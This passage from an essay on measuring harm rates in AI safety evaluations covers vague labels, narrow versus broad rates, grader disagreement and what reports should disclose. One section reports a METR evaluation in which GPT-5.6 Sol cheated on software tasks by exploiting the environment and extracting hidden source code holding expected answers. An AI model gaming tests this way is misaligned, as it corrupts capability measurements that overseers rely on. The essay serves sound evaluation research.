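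The models tie because the majority called a third of each model's borderline outputs harmful. More generally, suppose a borderline output matters w times as much as a definitely harmful one. Model A's total is then 40 + 60w and model B's is 55 + 15w, which are equal when w is 1/3. Someone who thinks w is less than 1/3 should prefer model A, and can make this choice without deciding whether the borderline outputs are really harmful.

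The narrow and broad rates also don't determine how the models compare at thresholds between them. If a middling threshold counted all 15 of model B's borderline outputs as harmful but none of model A's, the rates would be 4.0% for model A and 7.0% for model B, doubling model A's lead on the narrow rate. An evaluator with a graded scale should therefore plot both models' rates at every permitted threshold. Each point should use the same threshold for both models, because comparing model A's narrow rate with model B's broad rate would hold them to different standards.

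An evaluator has to decide which outputs are borderline. She might count an output as definitely harmful if at least 90% of careful graders consider "harmful" the only reasonable label. That threshold is a choice, so she should check how much the rates change at 80% or 95%. She can't rely much on the status of any single output, because people often failed to repeat their "unsure" answers about categories. The totals should be more stable, provided that changes in opposite directions roughly cancel out.

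### One interval, two readings

As with the joke series, an epistemicist treats the two rates as limits around a single true rate. For model A, that rate lies between 4.0% and 10.0%, and there is no reason to treat the midpoint, 7.0%, as the best guess.

A supervaluationist also accepts that the rate is between 4.0% and 10.0%, since this is true on every permitted threshold, but she denies that any exact figure is the rate. A degree theorist could add up degrees of truth. If every borderline output is half harmful, this gives 7.0% for model A and 6.25% for model B, though she would have to defend the choice of a half. On MacFarlane's view, an evaluator who publishes 6.0% is proposing a place to draw the line.

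Some intervals make sense only if each item has a hidden true label. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) assumes this and examines what the labels from several automated graders reveal about the true rate, allowing the graders to share mistakes in any way. Without outside information about the graders' accuracy, the labels are compatible with every true rate from 0% to 100%, however many the evaluator collects, because the graders might be responding to something unrelated to the truth.

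The evaluator can narrow this range if she knows how well a grader does on items whose true labels she has. Suppose a grader says "toxic" for a share m of items, catches at least a share a of the truly toxic ones, and clears at least a share b of the others. Then

(m + b − 1) ÷ b ≤ true rate ≤ m ÷ a

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 responses whose labels experts had settled. GPT-4, one of three older models they used, called 56.2% of the responses toxic, and correctly labelled 79.5% of the toxic ones and 87.1% of the rest. These figures put the true rate between 49.7% and 70.7%, and the experts' figure was 65.0%. When the researchers used only the number of "toxic" votes for each response, and not which model had cast them, the interval widened to between 34.8% and 73.1%.

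This is another reason to store each grader's labels separately. But like latent-class models, the method assumes that every item has a true label, so it works best for questions that everyone agrees have a right answer. Testing the graders only on clear cases wouldn't avoid the problem, because it would reveal little about their mistakes on borderline ones.

An evaluator who has no view on vagueness can safely publish both the narrow and the broad rate. She should not treat their midpoint as an estimate of the true rate, or expect the two rates to converge if she adds more graders. She can assign probabilities to where the true rate lies only if she accepts the epistemic account or something like it.

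### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In a June 2026 evaluation, METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, published several results for one contested label. It measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software set-up. METR counts it as cheating if a model improves its performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts:

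| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. METR gives an interval for each of the first two rules, which separates statistical uncertainty from the effect of the rule. Readers can also see which rule is standard, so no one can accuse METR of picking the rule that gave the most convenient answer.

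Excluding the contested attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model had not reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

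Unlike a borderline joke, this case is easy to label, because extracting the hidden source code is plainly cheating by METR's definition. The open question is what a time horizon should measure. A model that finds an exploit has shown some ability, though not the ability the task was meant to test. The definition could also produce borderline cases, for example if a model reads a useful file that the instructions neither offer nor forbid. METR would then have to decide whether to call this cheating before applying any of the three rules.

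### What safety studies report about their graders

Safety studies from 2026 describe disagreement in ways that are hard to compare. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.747 between the labels one automated grader gave under three wordings of the same instructions. This kappa measures the grader's consistency across wordings. One person also checked a limited sample, but the paper acknowledges that this check can't show how much people would disagree with one another or rule out errors that the person and the grader share.

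*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compares two automated graders, one based on GPT and one on Llama, using responses from 16 small language models. The graders' agreement was 0.75 on the HarmBench benchmark and 0.81 on the Simple Safety Tests benchmark. The remaining disagreement was enough to make the ranking of the models very unstable. A buyer who wants to know which model is safer would learn more from seeing both rankings than from the agreement figure.

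The same study reports an "ambiguity rate" for each model, which is close to the gap between a narrow and a broad rate. But ambiguous labels were especially common for responses that were low-quality or hard to interpret. A garbled answer may be impossible to grade even if it is not a borderline case of "harmful", so an evaluator should count such answers separately.

She should do the same with technical failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts a response as a safety failure if the automated grader breaks down or the software can't read its label. Under this cautious rule, a fault in the grading software can make a model look less safe. The paper rightly warns that its labels hold only for the stated grader, settings and wording of the instructions.

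The human labelling behind Li and colleagues' prompt-specific checklists is a better model. Three experts labelled each response without seeing the checklist, the automated grader's verdict or one another's labels. They reviewed disagreements only after recording their labels, so the original split is still available after they agree on a final answer. The automated grader also records the evidence for each verdict and any exemption it applied, so a reader can check whether two graders objected to the same thing.

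Good agreement with gold labels doesn't show that the labels measure harm. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) audits benchmarks in which a model judges whether a pictured situation is safe. On the chat portion of one benchmark, MSSBench, a rule based only on the image's dimensions matched 82.3% of the labels, which was as good as or better than six of seven commercial models. The paper proposes a "Benchmark Card" to state what a benchmark's labels measure. It also separates two abilities that a single score would mix: scoring the riskier of two scenes higher, and labelling both scenes correctly. A model with a misplaced threshold can do the first without the second.

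### What an evaluation report should state

These studies and the two-model example suggest publishing the items in the table. The right-hand column gives example entries for model A, with invented details.

| What to state | Entry for model A |
|---|---|
| Policy | Harassment policy, version 3, with its full text and all rulings so far |
| Graders | Twelve trained people, five per output, with an anonymous code for each |
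| Format | Select every reasonable label, then pick one; flag missing facts separately |
| Repeat consistency | After two weeks, graders repeated 90% of all labels and 67% of those on borderline outputs |
| Narrow and broad rates | 4.0% and 10.0% |
| Sampling error | ± 1.2 points on the narrow rate, ± 1.9 on the broad rate |
| Rule for the headline figure | Majority of forced choices, fixed before grading: 6.0% |
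| Ungradable outputs | None |

The policy's version number matters because a new ruling can change the harm rate even when the model hasn't changed. If mocking a colleague's competence counts as ridicule for the first time under version 4, the evaluator should regrade a sample of old outputs under that version. Otherwise a reader might mistake the effect of a stricter policy for a decline in the model's behaviour.

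For automated graders, the entry should name the exact model, the full grading prompt and the temperature. It should also give the number of labels per output, because in simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions based on one person's label differed from those based on the whole population's for 30% of items.

The report should also say who could change it before publication. METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review did not lead it to change its conclusions, but adds that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

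Sampling error needs its own row because it has a different remedy from threshold spread. The evaluator can calculate the 95% margin for a rate p from N outputs as

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ N)

For model A's narrow rate, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 1,000), or 1.2 percentage points. Ten times as many outputs would reduce it to about 0.4 points, but the six-point gap between the narrow and broad rates would stay about the same, because only a decision about the policy can close it.

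Some of the difference between the two models could also be due to chance. The broad rates differ by 3.0 points, with a margin of 2.4 if the two samples are independent, so model A probably produces more outputs that are harmful on at least one threshold. The narrow rates differ by 1.5 points, with a margin of 1.9, so the evaluator would need more outputs before claiming that model A is safer on the strictest definition of "harmful". With 10,000 outputs per model, that margin would be about 0.6.

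If she publishes one wide interval for model A, from 2.8% to 11.9%, it covers both kinds of uncertainty but doesn't show which kind she could reduce by testing more.

### When the interval crosses a limit

Suppose a company will release a model only if its harm rate is at most 5%. Model B exceeds the limit on both rates, at least in this sample. Model A's lower rate, 4.0%, meets the limit, but its higher rate, 10.0%, exceeds it. A similar problem could arise with AILuminate's top grade, which allows twelve violating responses out of 12,000. A system with eight definite violations and ten borderline ones would earn the grade under some permitted thresholds but not others.

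The company should first ask how the people who set the 5% limit meant to count. The limit is incomplete unless it specifies which outputs it covers, because it is much stricter for the broad rate than for the narrow one. If they meant to count by majority vote, model A fails at 6.0%, however wide the interval is.

If nobody considered which rate the limit applies to, the company has to decide now. It could apply the limit to the broad rate where a mistake could cost lives, such as in answers about self-harm, and to the narrow rate where blocking acceptable outputs does more damage than letting through mildly unpleasant ones. It could also read the 60 borderline outputs. If most of them are jokes about colleagues' competence, deciding whether such jokes count as harmful would settle those cases together. The developer could also train the model to avoid these jokes, whatever the decision.

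An epistemicist can treat the decision as an ordinary gamble. If wrongly releasing model A would be nine times as bad as wrongly delaying it, she should release it only if the probability that its true rate is above the limit is below 10%. A fuzzy-boundary theorist thinks there may be no fact about whether the rate is above the limit, but he can still compare how the borderline outputs would affect people with how the delay would affect them. The epistemicist could make that comparison too, and then she wouldn't have to estimate a probability that depends on a boundary nobody can find.

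One objection to publishing intervals is that people will quote whichever end suits them. Model A's developer will advertise 4.0%, and a competitor will mention only 10.0%. A company that wants to release the model anyway can also point to a wide interval and say that the evidence is inconclusive.

The best protection is to fix the headline rule before anyone sees the results and always print the two rates next to it. Chen and colleagues similarly require analysts using their statistical bounds to choose which patterns of agreement to rely on before looking at the main data, or to correct for having searched. An evaluator could go further and have people outside the developer set the permitted range, with published examples at each end.

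Publishing both rates also makes some manipulation easier to spot. If the developer persuades the evaluator to reclassify 20 definitely harmful outputs as borderline, the narrow rate drops from 4.0% to 2.0%, but the broad rate stays at 10.0%. To lower the broad rate, someone would have to reclassify borderline outputs as clearly acceptable, which is easier to challenge when the outputs and rulings are public.

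The other objection is that decisions need one line. A filter either blocks joke 10 or lets it through, and a company must either release model A or not. This is true, but the line used for a decision doesn't have to mark where the word "harmful" stops applying. A law that makes people adults at eighteen doesn't assume that childhood ends on a birthday. Legislators can choose eighteen because officials need a rule they can apply, and later legislators can change the age without having discovered anything about children.

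An evaluator could state her threshold along with her reason for it: "We count joke 11 and anything nastier as harmful, because we would rather block some acceptable jokes than let people humiliate their colleagues." Epistemicists and fuzzy-boundary theorists can both accept this rule, because it doesn't require knowing where a sharp boundary lies or believing that one exists. Critics can then dispute her reason, and if they persuade her to move the threshold to joke 9, she can publish the rate of harmful outputs in the old data under both rules.
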